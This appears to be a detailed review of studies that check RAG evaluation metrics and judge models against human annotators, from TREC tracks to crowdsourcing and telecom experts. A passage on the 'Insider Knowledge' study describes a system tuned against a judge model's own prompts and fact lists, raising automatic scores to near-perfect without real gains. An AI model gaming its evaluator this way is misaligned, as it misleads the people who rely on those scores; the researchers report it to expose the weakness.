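Orange's rubric combines correctness and relevance, so its scores are hard to use for checking a metric that measures only one of them. For example, a direct but false answer should score high on a response relevancy metric, but it gets a 2 on the rubric. A low correlation with the rubric scores would therefore not mean that the metric measures relevancy badly.

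The order of the levels is also debatable. An off-topic answer scores lower than a false one, although the customer will notice that an answer is off topic and may well believe a false one. A score of 4 covers both too little detail and too much. The level descriptions don't include "I don't know", which is the right answer to 15 of the 96 questions. The evaluators presumably gave it a 5 in those cases. Since metrics score such replies differently, these 15 questions could noticeably change a metric's correlation.

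Brabant reports Pearson's r between the evaluators because Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa are poorly suited to ordered scores. But weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are designed for ordered scores, and would also have shown whether one evaluator was consistently stricter. The 0.85 correlation between the evaluators has the same problem as the metrics' correlations, because it also compares answers to different questions. The evaluators might agree that the system did badly on a hard question and still disagree about which of two decent answers is better.

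A merged scale is defensible if the developer will use the metric only for one overall score. Otherwise it is better to have the evaluators label correctness, completeness and relevance separately, because separate labels can be combined later but can't be recovered from a single score.

### Metrics with and without a reference answer

A merged scale also affects the results of an earlier study from Italy, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024). The study tested one RAG system on 50 questions about books and 50 about film scripts from the NarrativeQA dataset, and on 50 Italian questions about asset management. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers. Three annotators who knew the subject scored them from 1 ("totally incorrect or irrelevant") to 5 (completely correct and fully relevant), then resolved their disagreements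 by discussion.

Two of the metrics use a reference answer. BEM is a small language model trained to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent, and Ragas answer correctness compares the claims in the two answers. The other two metrics, Ragas answer relevance and TruLens answer relevance, don't use a reference. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the annotators' scores.

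| Metric and judge model | Uses a reference? | Books | Films | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | yes | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Ragas answer correctness, GPT-3.5-turbo | yes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Ragas answer correctness, GPT-4-turbo | yes | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| TruLens answer relevance, GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| TruLens answer relevance, GPT-4-turbo | no | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
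| Ragas answer relevance, GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Ragas answer relevance, GPT-4-turbo | no | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The metrics that use a reference answer agreed with the annotators clearly better than those that don't on books and films. Oro and colleagues conclude that language models still have trouble evaluating answers without a reference. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the annotators could see the reference answer and scored mainly for correctness, which answer relevance isn't designed to measure. A fairer test would have a judge model rate correctness with and without the reference.

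The finance results are much less certain. With 50 questions, the 95% interval for answer correctness with GPT-4-turbo is about 0.28 to 0.71, and for BEM it is −0.08 to 0.46. The choice of judge model also mattered far more on finance. The two judges' answer correctness scores had a correlation of 0.98 on films but only 0.26 on finance. Oro and colleagues suggest that the financial questions were harder to evaluate because many required information from several paragraphs and had long, conversational reference answers. Both judges are now old, and a current one might do better.

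Like the Orange study, Oro and colleagues tested only one system, so differences in question difficulty may have raised any of these correlations. Using reference answers may make this more likely, because when a question has a short, simple reference answer, the system is more likely to get it right and a metric can more easily confirm the match.

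## Trained assessors and a judge model in the TREC RAG track

At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year, many systems answer the same questions. Researchers can therefore test whether a metric distinguishes between systems, which they can't do by studying only one. In the 2024 RAG track, trained NIST assessors checked whether the passages cited in each answer supported it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) compared the assessors' labels with those of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that later models have surpassed.

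The comparison covered 45 runs, or sets of answers from one system, on 36 questions, which TREC calls topics. The topics came from Bing's search logs and called for long answers. Systems drew on a collection of about 113.5 million web passages and divided each answer into sentences. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages.

The assessment unit was a sentence together with one passage it cited. There were three labels:

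- full support (1 point): the passage supports everything in the sentence
- partial support (0.5 points): the passage supports only part of it
- no support (0 points): the passage supports none of it

Two scores summarise the labels for an answer:

weighted precision = points / citations judged

weighted recall = points / all sentences in the answer

If one sentence is fully supported, another is partly supported and a third has no citation, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. Both scores are stricter than Ragas faithfulness, which counts support from anywhere in the retrieved context.

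### Labelling only the first citation

Each human label required reading a passage, typically of 500 to 1,000 characters, and the organisers did not have the resources to have every citation read. To cover more topics, they had both the assessors and GPT-4o judge only the first citation of each sentence, rather than all the citations for a few topics. This produced 10,907 human labels.

Judging only the first citation in each sentence makes statistical sense, because several labels for the same sentence provide less new information than labels for a new topic. But it also changes what the scores mean. A sentence gets no credit if only its second citation supports it, and a sentence that combines facts from two passages is usually rated as partially supported at best. Superfluous citations after the first do not lower the score.

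The comparison between GPT-4o and the assessors is still fair, since both judged the same pairs, but it doesn't test how well a judge model combines evidence from several passages. Thakur and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once, and their informal impression was that it did better with one.

### Matching labels in 56% of pairs

On 22 topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch, and GPT-4o gave the same label for 56% of them. On the other 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the two labels matched for 72% of 4,165 pairs.

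The published label counts and agreement figures are enough to reconstruct the full comparison for the pairs labelled from scratch:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

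Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors was 0.33, or 0.43 with linear weights. GPT-4o was more lenient, giving a higher label than the assessor in 31% of pairs and a lower one in 13%. When an assessor found no support, GPT-4o agreed only about 40% of the time, so a developer relying on it to catch unsupported sentences would have missed most of those the assessors caught.

Whether 56% is a poor result depends on how often two assessors would have given the same label. That rate can't be determined from the study, which has no second set of assessor labels for an ordinary sample of pairs.

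### How the ranking of systems survived

Despite these differences, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the runs similarly. Kendall's τ between their run scores was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, in both conditions. The 45 runs form 990 pairs, and a τ of 0.79 means that about 104 of those pairs (roughly 10%) are in opposite orders.

Part of the explanation is that uniform leniency doesn't change the order of the runs. Averaging over a run's pairs also removes much of the remaining error. GPT-4o's points exceeded the assessor's by an average of 0.11 per pair, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Each run had about 150 pairs labelled from scratch. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of a run's average error would be about 0.39/√150 = 0.03.

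In the published results, GPT-4o gave higher precision scores than the assessors did to all 44 runs, excluding one run with an apparent data fault. The difference averaged 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The assessors' scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.79, so errors of this size seldom reversed the order of two runs unless their scores were close.

The omitted run scored 0.08 with the assessors and 0.70 with GPT-4o. Its answers averaged 1.7 sentences in the assessors' results table and 14.1 in GPT-4o's, so most of its human labels were probably missing. An outlier like this is worth investigating before attributing the gap to the judge model.

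The ranking is much less dependable for runs that are close together. The assessors gave two of the best runs, both from the TREMA-UNH team, precision scores of 0.78 and 0.71, while GPT-4o gave them 0.85 and 0.86, reversing their order. A developer usually compares two similar versions of one system, and a τ calculated over 45 very different runs is little help in choosing between them. A within-question correlation between the two versions would be more informative.

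### Did seeing GPT-4o's label change the assessors' minds?

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own opinion tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring could explain why agreement rose from 56% to 72%. However, the two conditions used different topics, and some topics may have been easier to judge.

GPT-4o used "partial support", the label on which it and the assessors disagreed most, slightly less often in the second set of topics. If the assessors had agreed with each type of GPT-4o label at the same rate as when they worked from scratch, agreement in the second set would have been 57%. The mix of labels therefore explains about one point of the 16-point difference in agreement. The topics or the assessors may have differed in other ways.

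The pattern of disagreement also fits anchoring, since a suggestion is most likely to sway someone on a borderline case, where either label seems reasonable. Disagreements by one step, such as partial against full support, fell from 37% of pairs to 20%, while disagreements between full and no support stayed at about 7%. If seeing the label had mainly alerted assessors to text they had overlooked, these large disagreements should have fallen too. But the assessors still changed 28% of GPT-4o's labels, mostly to lower ones, so they did not simply approve what they saw.

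An experiment with a proper control group found a much larger effect on a different task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, all groups labelled the same 200 excerpts, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. The themes chosen by at least three of five unaided workers overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%.

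The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of the model. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its text suggestions, although its output was the same. Agreement among the workers rose as well. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five workers backed 38% of them, up from 8% without help. High inter-annotator agreement therefore doesn't rule out anchoring. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so trained assessors checking a passage may be harder to sway, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge.

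In some of the conditions listed on NIST's data page *2024 RAG Search Track*, TREC also showed assessors a judge model's relevance rating for the retrieved passage they were rating. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that this help did not appear to increase the correlation with fully manual assessments, and they saw no obvious benefit to justify its cost.

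If annotators see the metric's output before labelling, their labels are unsuitable for measuring how well the metric agrees with humans, because they are partly derived from the metric. But annotators who label unaided get tired, miss details and change their standards as they work, as Dietz (2026) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. She proposes that people write down the facts a good answer should contain and a model then looks for them in the answers.

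A simpler remedy is to reveal the model's label only after the annotator records a first judgement, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did in a study of text classification. Researchers can then measure agreement using the first judgements, and annotators can correct oversights when they look again. In that study, the model found several examples that the annotators had missed.

### Judging the disagreements again

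Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessor from each topic, 537 in all. An independent person then labelled them from scratch to help determine whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right.

| Independent person's label | Assessor had worked from scratch | Assessor had seen GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Matched the first assessor | 31% | 37% |
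| Matched neither | 18% | 11% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Kappa with the first assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that judge models can be a reliable alternative to people for assessing support. The result does count against treating the assessors' labels as the truth. It can also be used to compare GPT-4o's accuracy with the assessors', if the independent person's labels are taken as correct:

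difference in accuracy = share of pairs in dispute × (matches with GPT-4o − matches with assessor)

For the pairs labelled from scratch, this gives 0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31) = 0.09 in GPT-4o's favour. Pairs on which the two agreed don't affect the difference, because both were right or both were wrong.

The labels that GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on affect GPT-4o's overall accuracy, but nobody re-judged them. If all these shared labels were right, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.51 = 0.78. If a fifth of them were wrong, it was 0.67. Re-judging a random sample of agreements along with the 537 disagreements would have narrowed this range. The kappas in the table can't replace that sample because they cover only pairs where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so a new label that matches one can't match the other.

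The larger weakness is that only one person relabelled the disputed pairs. This person labelled half of them "full support", whereas the first assessors had labelled 47% of them "no support". GPT-4o had given the higher label in 70% of the disputes over pairs labelled from scratch, so anyone with a lenient standard would tend to agree with it. Another independent person with a stricter standard might well have agreed more with the assessors. Having several people label the same disputed pairs would show how much the result depends on the standard.

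Labels from a second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, supported GPT-4o over the assessors even more clearly. On the pairs first labelled from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. This only weakly confirms GPT-4o's labels, because language models can make the same mistakes. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed more with each other than with manual labels.

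Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for clustered data, three such judges provide about as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones. The exact figure may not apply to support assessment, which is a different task.

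### Errors on both sides

Thakur and colleagues also read some of the disputed pairs and describe the mistakes they found, without counting them. GPT-4o made three kinds of error:

- It treated related terms as equivalent, such as "police" and "security specialists".
- It overlooked part of a sentence, especially the end, and gave full support too readily.
- It gave partial support when the passage shared only the sentence's theme.

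The assessors' errors came mainly from careless reading. They sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage and chose "no support". In one case, the sentence being judged said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor found no support.

Assessors also occasionally labeled a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic. For example, an assessor accepted a sentence about Swift's relationship with Harry Styles, although the passage excerpt doesn't mention him. Asking assessors to mark the words in the passage that support each sentence would make both kinds of mistake easier to find.

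### The 2025 track

In 2025, the track replaced short search queries with requests of several sentences. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took over as the judge for support. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compare the model's scores with those of NIST assessors on 17 requests, again using only the first citation. They call the model a reliable substitute for manual evaluation at the run level, but say that results for individual requests varied more.

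For the 55 runs with both scores, the published figures give a Kendall's τ of about 0.84 for weighted recall. GPT-OSS 120B scored all of these runs higher than the assessors did, by 0.13 on average, but the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. Because the gap varies, the judge can rank two runs in the wrong order relative to the assessors even when it scores them far apart. It gave a run from Johns Hopkins University 0.79 and one from the University of Tokyo 0.60, while the assessors gave them 0.48 and 0.54. The overview doesn't compare individual labels, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS 120B matched the assessors more often than GPT-4o had.

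Agreement was weaker in RAGTIME, another 2025 TREC track, in which systems write reports from news articles in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Auto-ARGUE, an evaluation program that used a Llama 3 70B model as judge. For sentence support, Kendall's τ between the program's and the human run scores was 0.66, and the Pearson correlation for scores on individual topics was only 0.44.

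The human scores in RAGTIME are based partly on labels from a model. An error in distributing the work left 7,961 of 25,032 support labels missing, and the organisers filled them in with GPT-5 Mini. On 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. Lawrie and colleagues say this is similar to the agreement they found when they themselves checked a small sample of the assessors' labels. If so, GPT-5 Mini may have agreed with the assessors about as often as another person would, but the labels need more checking.

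### When systems are built around the judge

A high τ applies to the systems that were tested, and it can fall when developers use the judge to improve their systems. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to UMBRELA, a prompt that has a judge model rate the relevance of retrieved passages. Its τ with human assessments was 0.89 in an earlier test. It dropped to 0.63 once the systems used UMBRELA's labels to reorder their results, and to 0.38 among the top performers.

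To study the problem, Dietz and colleagues built a RAG system called Crucible that could use Auto-ARGUE's prompts. Before submitting a report, Crucible ran Auto-ARGUE's citation check on every sentence and deleted those that failed. In tests on an earlier TREC collection, this raised the automatic citation score by 18% to 20%. In another test, they also gave Crucible the list of facts that the assessors wanted a report to contain, and its scores rose to between 0.97 and 0.99, though the researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements.

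But filtering citations may also improve the answers. In early results from RAGTIME 2025, it raised the automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, Crucible's versions ranged from about 0.59 to 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the automatic score no longer distinguished better versions from worse ones.

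These two sets of scores come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. In Lawrie and colleagues' final RAGTIME results, nine Crucible runs scored between 0.83 and 0.96 with Auto-ARGUE and between 0.49 and 0.64 with the mostly human labels. Many runs from other teams had gaps just as large, so much of the difference probably comes from Auto-ARGUE's general leniency rather than from Crucible's use of its prompts.

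A judge model can still be useful if the developers did not build their system around it. In the 2025 RAG track, the assessors gave three Crucible runs precision scores of 0.81, 0.70 and 0.59. GPT-OSS 120B ranked the runs in the same order, with scores of 0.90, 0.78 and 0.75, but the difference between the last two was only 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the assessors' scores.

Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that hide the evaluation prompts and lists of expected facts from developers. A team evaluating its own system can do something similar by using one judge model and prompt during development and another for the final test. The team also needs new human labels after building a judge into the system, because the earlier agreement figures were measured on answers that the judge had not filtered.

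## Crowd workers as annotators in the CrowdRAG-25 study

Trained assessors are scarce and expensive, so many researchers hire annotators through crowdsourcing platforms, where many people do short tasks for small fees. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works for RAG. Its collection, CrowdRAG-25, uses the 301 topics of the TREC 2024 RAG track. Each topic has three answers by paid human writers and three by GPT-4o, all about 250 words long and based on the same 20 retrieved passages.

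Crowd workers compared the answers for 65 of the topics. Each topic had six answers, which form 15 pairs, so there were 975 pairs in all. The researchers also showed 377 of these pairs in reverse order, which brought the total to 1,352. Five workers judged each pair on seven dimensions, giving 1,352 × 5 × 7 = 47,320 judgements.

### Recruitment, time limits and pay

The researchers recruited 420 workers on Prolific, a platform for online studies. They accepted only people who had English as their primary language, lived in a country where it is an official language, had completed at least 500 earlier tasks, and had an approval rate above 99%.

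Each questionnaire contained 15 pairs and paid $5.50. Workers took 25 minutes on average, so they earned $13.20 an hour. The whole study cost $3,672.54 including pilots, fees and tax, or about 8 cents per judgement.

An average of 25 minutes per questionnaire gave workers 100 seconds to read each pair of answers, about 500 words, and answer seven questions. The researchers rejected any questionnaire finished in under 10 minutes and had someone else redo it. That limit allows 20 seconds per answer, enough for a fast reader to read half of it, so it caught workers who couldn't have read the answers but missed those who skimmed them. The researchers also logged clicks and viewing times to detect spam. They relied on five votes per pair and a statistical model to deal with workers who misunderstood the task or did it badly.

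Researchers now also have to consider whether workers are letting a language model answer for them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that AI agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks. The problem may still be rare in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of those from a thirteenth. One of Prolific's checks detects AI assistance only in free-text answers, so it can't help when workers just click on the better of two texts. If workers copy a model's choices, a validation study partly measures how well models agree with each other.

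### Agreement before and after removing workers

Workers could choose a neutral option on every dimension except overall quality. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for all workers, then after the researchers removed roughly the weakest quarter of them, and then after they also excluded pairs that the crowd couldn't tell apart.

| Dimension | Which answer...? | All workers | Weakest quarter removed | Distinguishable pairs only |
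|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | better answers the query | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Logical coherence | is easier to follow | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Stylistic coherence | is more consistent in style | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Broad coverage | covers more aspects of the topic | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Deep coverage | explains in more detail | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Internal consistency | better shows how different views fit together | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
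| Overall quality | is better overall | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

An alpha of 0.19 is very low, but it describes agreement between single workers, and a crowd label combines several votes. If the workers' errors are independent, the reliability of k combined votes is approximately

reliability = k × α / (1 + (k − 1) × α)

With five workers and an alpha of 0.19, this gives 0.54. Reaching 0.80 would take 17 workers per pair. Adding workers is therefore an expensive alternative to removing them.

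### How MACE estimates competence

To identify the weakest workers, Gienapp and colleagues used MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a model from *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013). It needs only several people's labels for the same items, not the correct answers. MACE assumes that every item has one true label and that, for each vote, a worker either gives that label or "spams", picking a label out of habit regardless of the item.

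1. The program starts with random guesses about each worker's competence, the probability that the worker isn't spamming, and about which labels the worker picks when spamming.
2. From these guesses and the votes, it calculates how probable each label is as the true label of each item.
3. It then calculates how likely each vote is to be spam. A vote that differs from the true label must be spam, while a matching vote may be spam that was right by luck.
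4. It uses these probabilities to update each worker's competence and habits.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, 50 times in the original version. It does this from 100 random starting points and keeps the solution that fits the votes best.

Suppose a worker with a competence of 0.9 prefers answer A, and two workers with a competence of 0.2 prefer answer B. All three pick A or B equally often when spamming. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152. If B is better, it is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018. The probability that A is better is then 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018) = 0.89, so MACE selects A although two of the three workers preferred B.

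Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which they had expert labels. In the better of two versions, its estimates of workers' competence correlated at 0.90 or higher with their actual accuracy. A worker's average agreement with the others correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.73 to 0.81. But MACE's labels were only slightly more accurate than a simple majority vote on two tasks (93% against 90%, and 94% against 93%), and both methods reached 99% on the third.

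### Higher agreement or more accurate labels?

Hovy and colleagues warn that dropping the annotators who agree least always raises the agreement score, however good their labels are, until only one annotator is left. MACE keeps every annotator and gives their votes different weights. Gienapp and colleagues used these weights for their final labels, but removed workers to get the higher alphas.

Dropping the annotator who agrees least with the others tends to raise agreement even when the votes are random. If five people judged 15 pairs by flipping coins and the analyst dropped the one who agreed least with the others, the remaining votes would have an alpha of about 0.09 on average. With 150 pairs per person, the figure would be only about 0.03, because chance differences between people shrink as they judge more pairs. The workers in CrowdRAG-25 judged about 16 pairs each, so some of the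 rise from 0.19 to 0.41 may be artificial, though it is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

Dropping pairs with low agreement also raises alpha automatically. The researchers dropped 290 pairs (21%) because no option had won three of the five votes on at least four of the seven dimensions. If five workers chose at random among three options on a single dimension, 37% of pairs would split two-two-one, and dropping those would raise alpha from 0 to 0.12. The effect on each dimension was probably smaller in the study, because its rule combined several dimensions.

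Even when workers really do differ, they may not differ in competence. MACE assumes one true label, so a worker with unusual but reasonable preferences looks like a spammer. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE in *Balancing Quality and Variation* on two datasets that included known spammers, one about harmful language and one about crowd workers' opinions of their jobs. On the first, MACE identified spammers best when it removed no more than about 4% of annotators. On the second, removing annotators didn't improve the results at all. When more than about 5% were removed, the average labels drifted away from those of the honest annotators. Gienapp and colleagues removed about five times that share, though the same limit may not apply to RAG because these tasks were more subjective than comparing two answers to a query.

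One way to check the gain is to estimate each worker's competence on half of their pairs and measure agreement on the other half. This would remove the part of the gain due to chance. The published data, the *Webis Crowd RAG Corpus 2025*, contains the individual votes this requires. However, workers who share the majority's mistakes would still look competent.

Measuring the workers' accuracy requires evidence from outside the crowd. The researchers could add test pairs with an obvious right choice, such as a pair whose second answer is off topic. They could also have specialists label a random sample of ordinary pairs. If the removed workers agreed with the specialists about as often as the remaining workers did, the filter would have removed legitimate opinions rather than errors.

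### Thirty pairs that divided the experts too

Three of the study's authors judged 30 of the 290 pairs on which the crowd workers had split. Their mean alpha was 0.03, compared with −0.07 for the workers on all 290. The workers' alpha is low partly because the researchers selected these pairs for the workers' disagreement. The authors' votes played no part in the selection, so their low alpha is better evidence that the pairs were hard to judge, although 30 pairs give only a rough estimate.

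Poor workers therefore can't explain all of the disagreement. But MACE doesn't account for an item's difficulty, so it attributes all of the disagreement to the workers. A worker who happened to receive several close pairs could get a low competence score and be removed.

The authors chose "neutral" more often than the workers and had higher raw agreement. "Neutral" is the correct label if two answers are equally good. But when most labels are neutral, alpha can be close to zero despite high raw agreement, as kappa sometimes was in the ragR study. The raw agreement figures would show whether the authors disagreed or mostly agreed that the pairs were ties.

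Checks of a metric should treat ties separately. The metric can't choose correctly when neither answer is better, but leaving out all tied pairs makes it look more dependable than it will be in use. It is best to report the share of pairs with no majority and give the results with and without them. A good metric should also give the two answers in a tied pair similar scores.

Clearer instructions can sometimes resolve disagreement without removing any workers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled political texts for 14 classification tasks and found that the texts they disagreed about also divided crowd workers and language models. For one task, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from labelling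 the same texts a second time. In CrowdRAG-25, stylistic coherence had the lowest initial agreement, and a question such as which answer has the more consistent style leaves a lot to each worker's interpretation.

### Rating answers one at a time

Gienapp and colleagues also tried pointwise ratings, in which workers score each answer by itself. Five workers rated each of 47 answers on four-point scales, for example from "very basic" to "very detailed". After the same correction with MACE, the mean alpha was 0.21, compared with 0.41 for pairwise judgments.

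Differences in strictness may explain part of the gap, because they lower alpha for ratings but cancel out in a paired comparison. The two tests also used different items, and 47 answers is a small sample.

Pointwise labels can be reliable if the task is more concrete. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three professionals with experience of RAG evaluation compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their agreement was 0.79 on a weighted version of Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters. They had also been screened for expertise, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the task rather than the people.

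Paired comparisons become expensive as the number of systems grows. Six answers to a question form 15 pairs, but 20 answers form 190. They also provide only relative judgements. Gienapp and colleagues converted the choices into grades from 1 to 6 with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a strength such that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The grades rank answers within a topic, so the best of six poor answers still gets a 6.

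### GPT-4o's judgements and the crowd's

GPT-4o was given the same instructions as the workers and judged the 377 pairs they had seen in both orders. Its mean alpha with the crowd's final labels was only 0.10, whether it judged all seven dimensions at once or one at a time. Its own judgments agreed much more closely between the two answer orders, with mean alphas of 0.65 and 0.76 for these two ways of judging. A judge model can therefore give stable results that agree poorly with human preferences.

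GPT-4o's judgements on different dimensions were also highly correlated, which suggests that it formed a general preference and applied it to every question. The largest gap between GPT-4o and the workers was on deep coverage, where its agreement with them was no better than chance, even though this was one of the two dimensions on which the workers agreed most with each other.

Gienapp and colleagues conclude that language models fail to produce correct judgements of this kind. That conclusion depends on the crowd's labels being correct, which they didn't check on ordinary pairs. They also omit a natural baseline, the agreement between one worker and the combined label of the other four. Single workers had an alpha of only 0.19 with each other, which makes the 0.10 for GPT-4o less surprising. GPT-4o had also written half the answers, so it may have favoured its own.

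The result may not hold for other tasks or newer models. GPT-4o agreed better with the trained assessors in the study by Thakur and colleagues, where the question was more definite: whether a passage supports a sentence. In the political classification tasks, Nakamura and colleagues, who served as the three human coders themselves, found that recent models agreed with their codes more than crowd workers did.

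Older text-comparison metrics also agreed poorly with the crowd. For each topic, Gienapp and colleagues took the top-graded answer as the reference and used BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore (which compares word embeddings) to rank the other five. The Spearman correlations with the crowd's rankings were between 0.09 and 0.34.

### No questions about facts or sources

The workers never judged factual correctness or consistency with the sources, which is the most important limitation for checking RAG metrics. Gienapp and colleagues left out both because judging them requires closely comparing the answer with its documents.

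The workers spent an average of 100 seconds on each pair of answers, much less time than they would need to read all the cited passages. GPT-4o's answers cite 9.2 passages on average and the human writers' answers cite 6.3. Allowing for overlap, a pair with one answer from each cites about 12 different passages. At about 125 words per passage, that is roughly 1,500 words, which would take about six minutes to read, not including any checking.

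CrowdRAG-25 can't validate a metric for faithfulness or factual correctness. Despite its name, "topical correctness" is closest to response relevancy, because workers chose the answer that better addressed the query. An answer with invented details could be preferred for both topical correctness and coverage. The workers gave GPT-4o's answers an average grade of 4.1 and the human writers' answers 3.0, but these grades don't show which answers were more accurate.

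## Subject specialists as annotators in telecommunications and other fields

The crowd workers in CrowdRAG-25 did not check facts, a task that may require knowledge of the subject. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) at the telecoms company Ericsson had specialists mark a RAG system's answers right or wrong, and compared these judgments with Ragas scores.

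### 715 questions about mobile networks

Specialists drew the 715 test questions and their reference answers from the technical standards for mobile networks. The retriever returned one passage per question, so the generator had either the right passage or a wrong one. Three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, generated the answers: the original, one fine-tuned for the telecom task, and one trained on telecom text before the same fine-tuning. Mistral-7B was also the main judge model, with GPT-3.5 as an alternative. Both Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 are now far behind current models.

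The specialists assessed all 2,145 answers from the three versions. The paper doesn't report how many specialists took part, how often they agreed, or whether they saw the Ragas scores first. It gives the share of high-scoring answers that the specialists called right and the share of low-scoring answers they called wrong. Each cell below lists the figures for the original model, the fine-tuned one and the one with both kinds of training, in that order.

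| Metric | Right, if the score is above 0.7 | Wrong, if the score is below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.87 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.74 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Both metrics past the limit | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.89 |

Roychowdhury and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and factual correctness are both reliable enough to use, but the evidence is much better for factual correctness. If 70% of answers were right, a high faithfulness score would raise the chance of a right answer only to 74%. The paper doesn't report the actual share of right answers or the number of answers that scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding faithfulness to factual correctness hardly helped to confirm right answers, but it did help to identify wrong ones.

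Faithfulness was also at a disadvantage in this test because the specialists judged correctness. The original model averaged 0.71 for faithfulness even with the wrong passage.

### Why the cosine metrics failed

Response relevancy and answer similarity (which compares the answer with the reference) both depend on the cosine similarity of embeddings, and their scores changed greatly with the embedding model. When the retriever had found the right passage, response relevancy averaged 0.90 with one embedding model and 0.78 with another. After the researchers adapted these two models to telecom text, the averages fell to 0.70 and 0.55. Factual correctness stayed at 0.76 or 0.77 throughout, so the answers had hardly changed. Because the meaning of a score such as 0.70 depends on the embedding model, a developer can't set a sensible threshold for it.

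The researchers rejected context relevance for a different reason. The 2023 formula they used depends on the length of the context. For one question, the judge found the right sentence, but the score was 0.018 because the passage was so long.

The specialists judged whether answers were correct, so their judgments can't show whether response relevancy scores match human ratings of relevance. The metric might still rank answers sensibly when used with a single embedding model.

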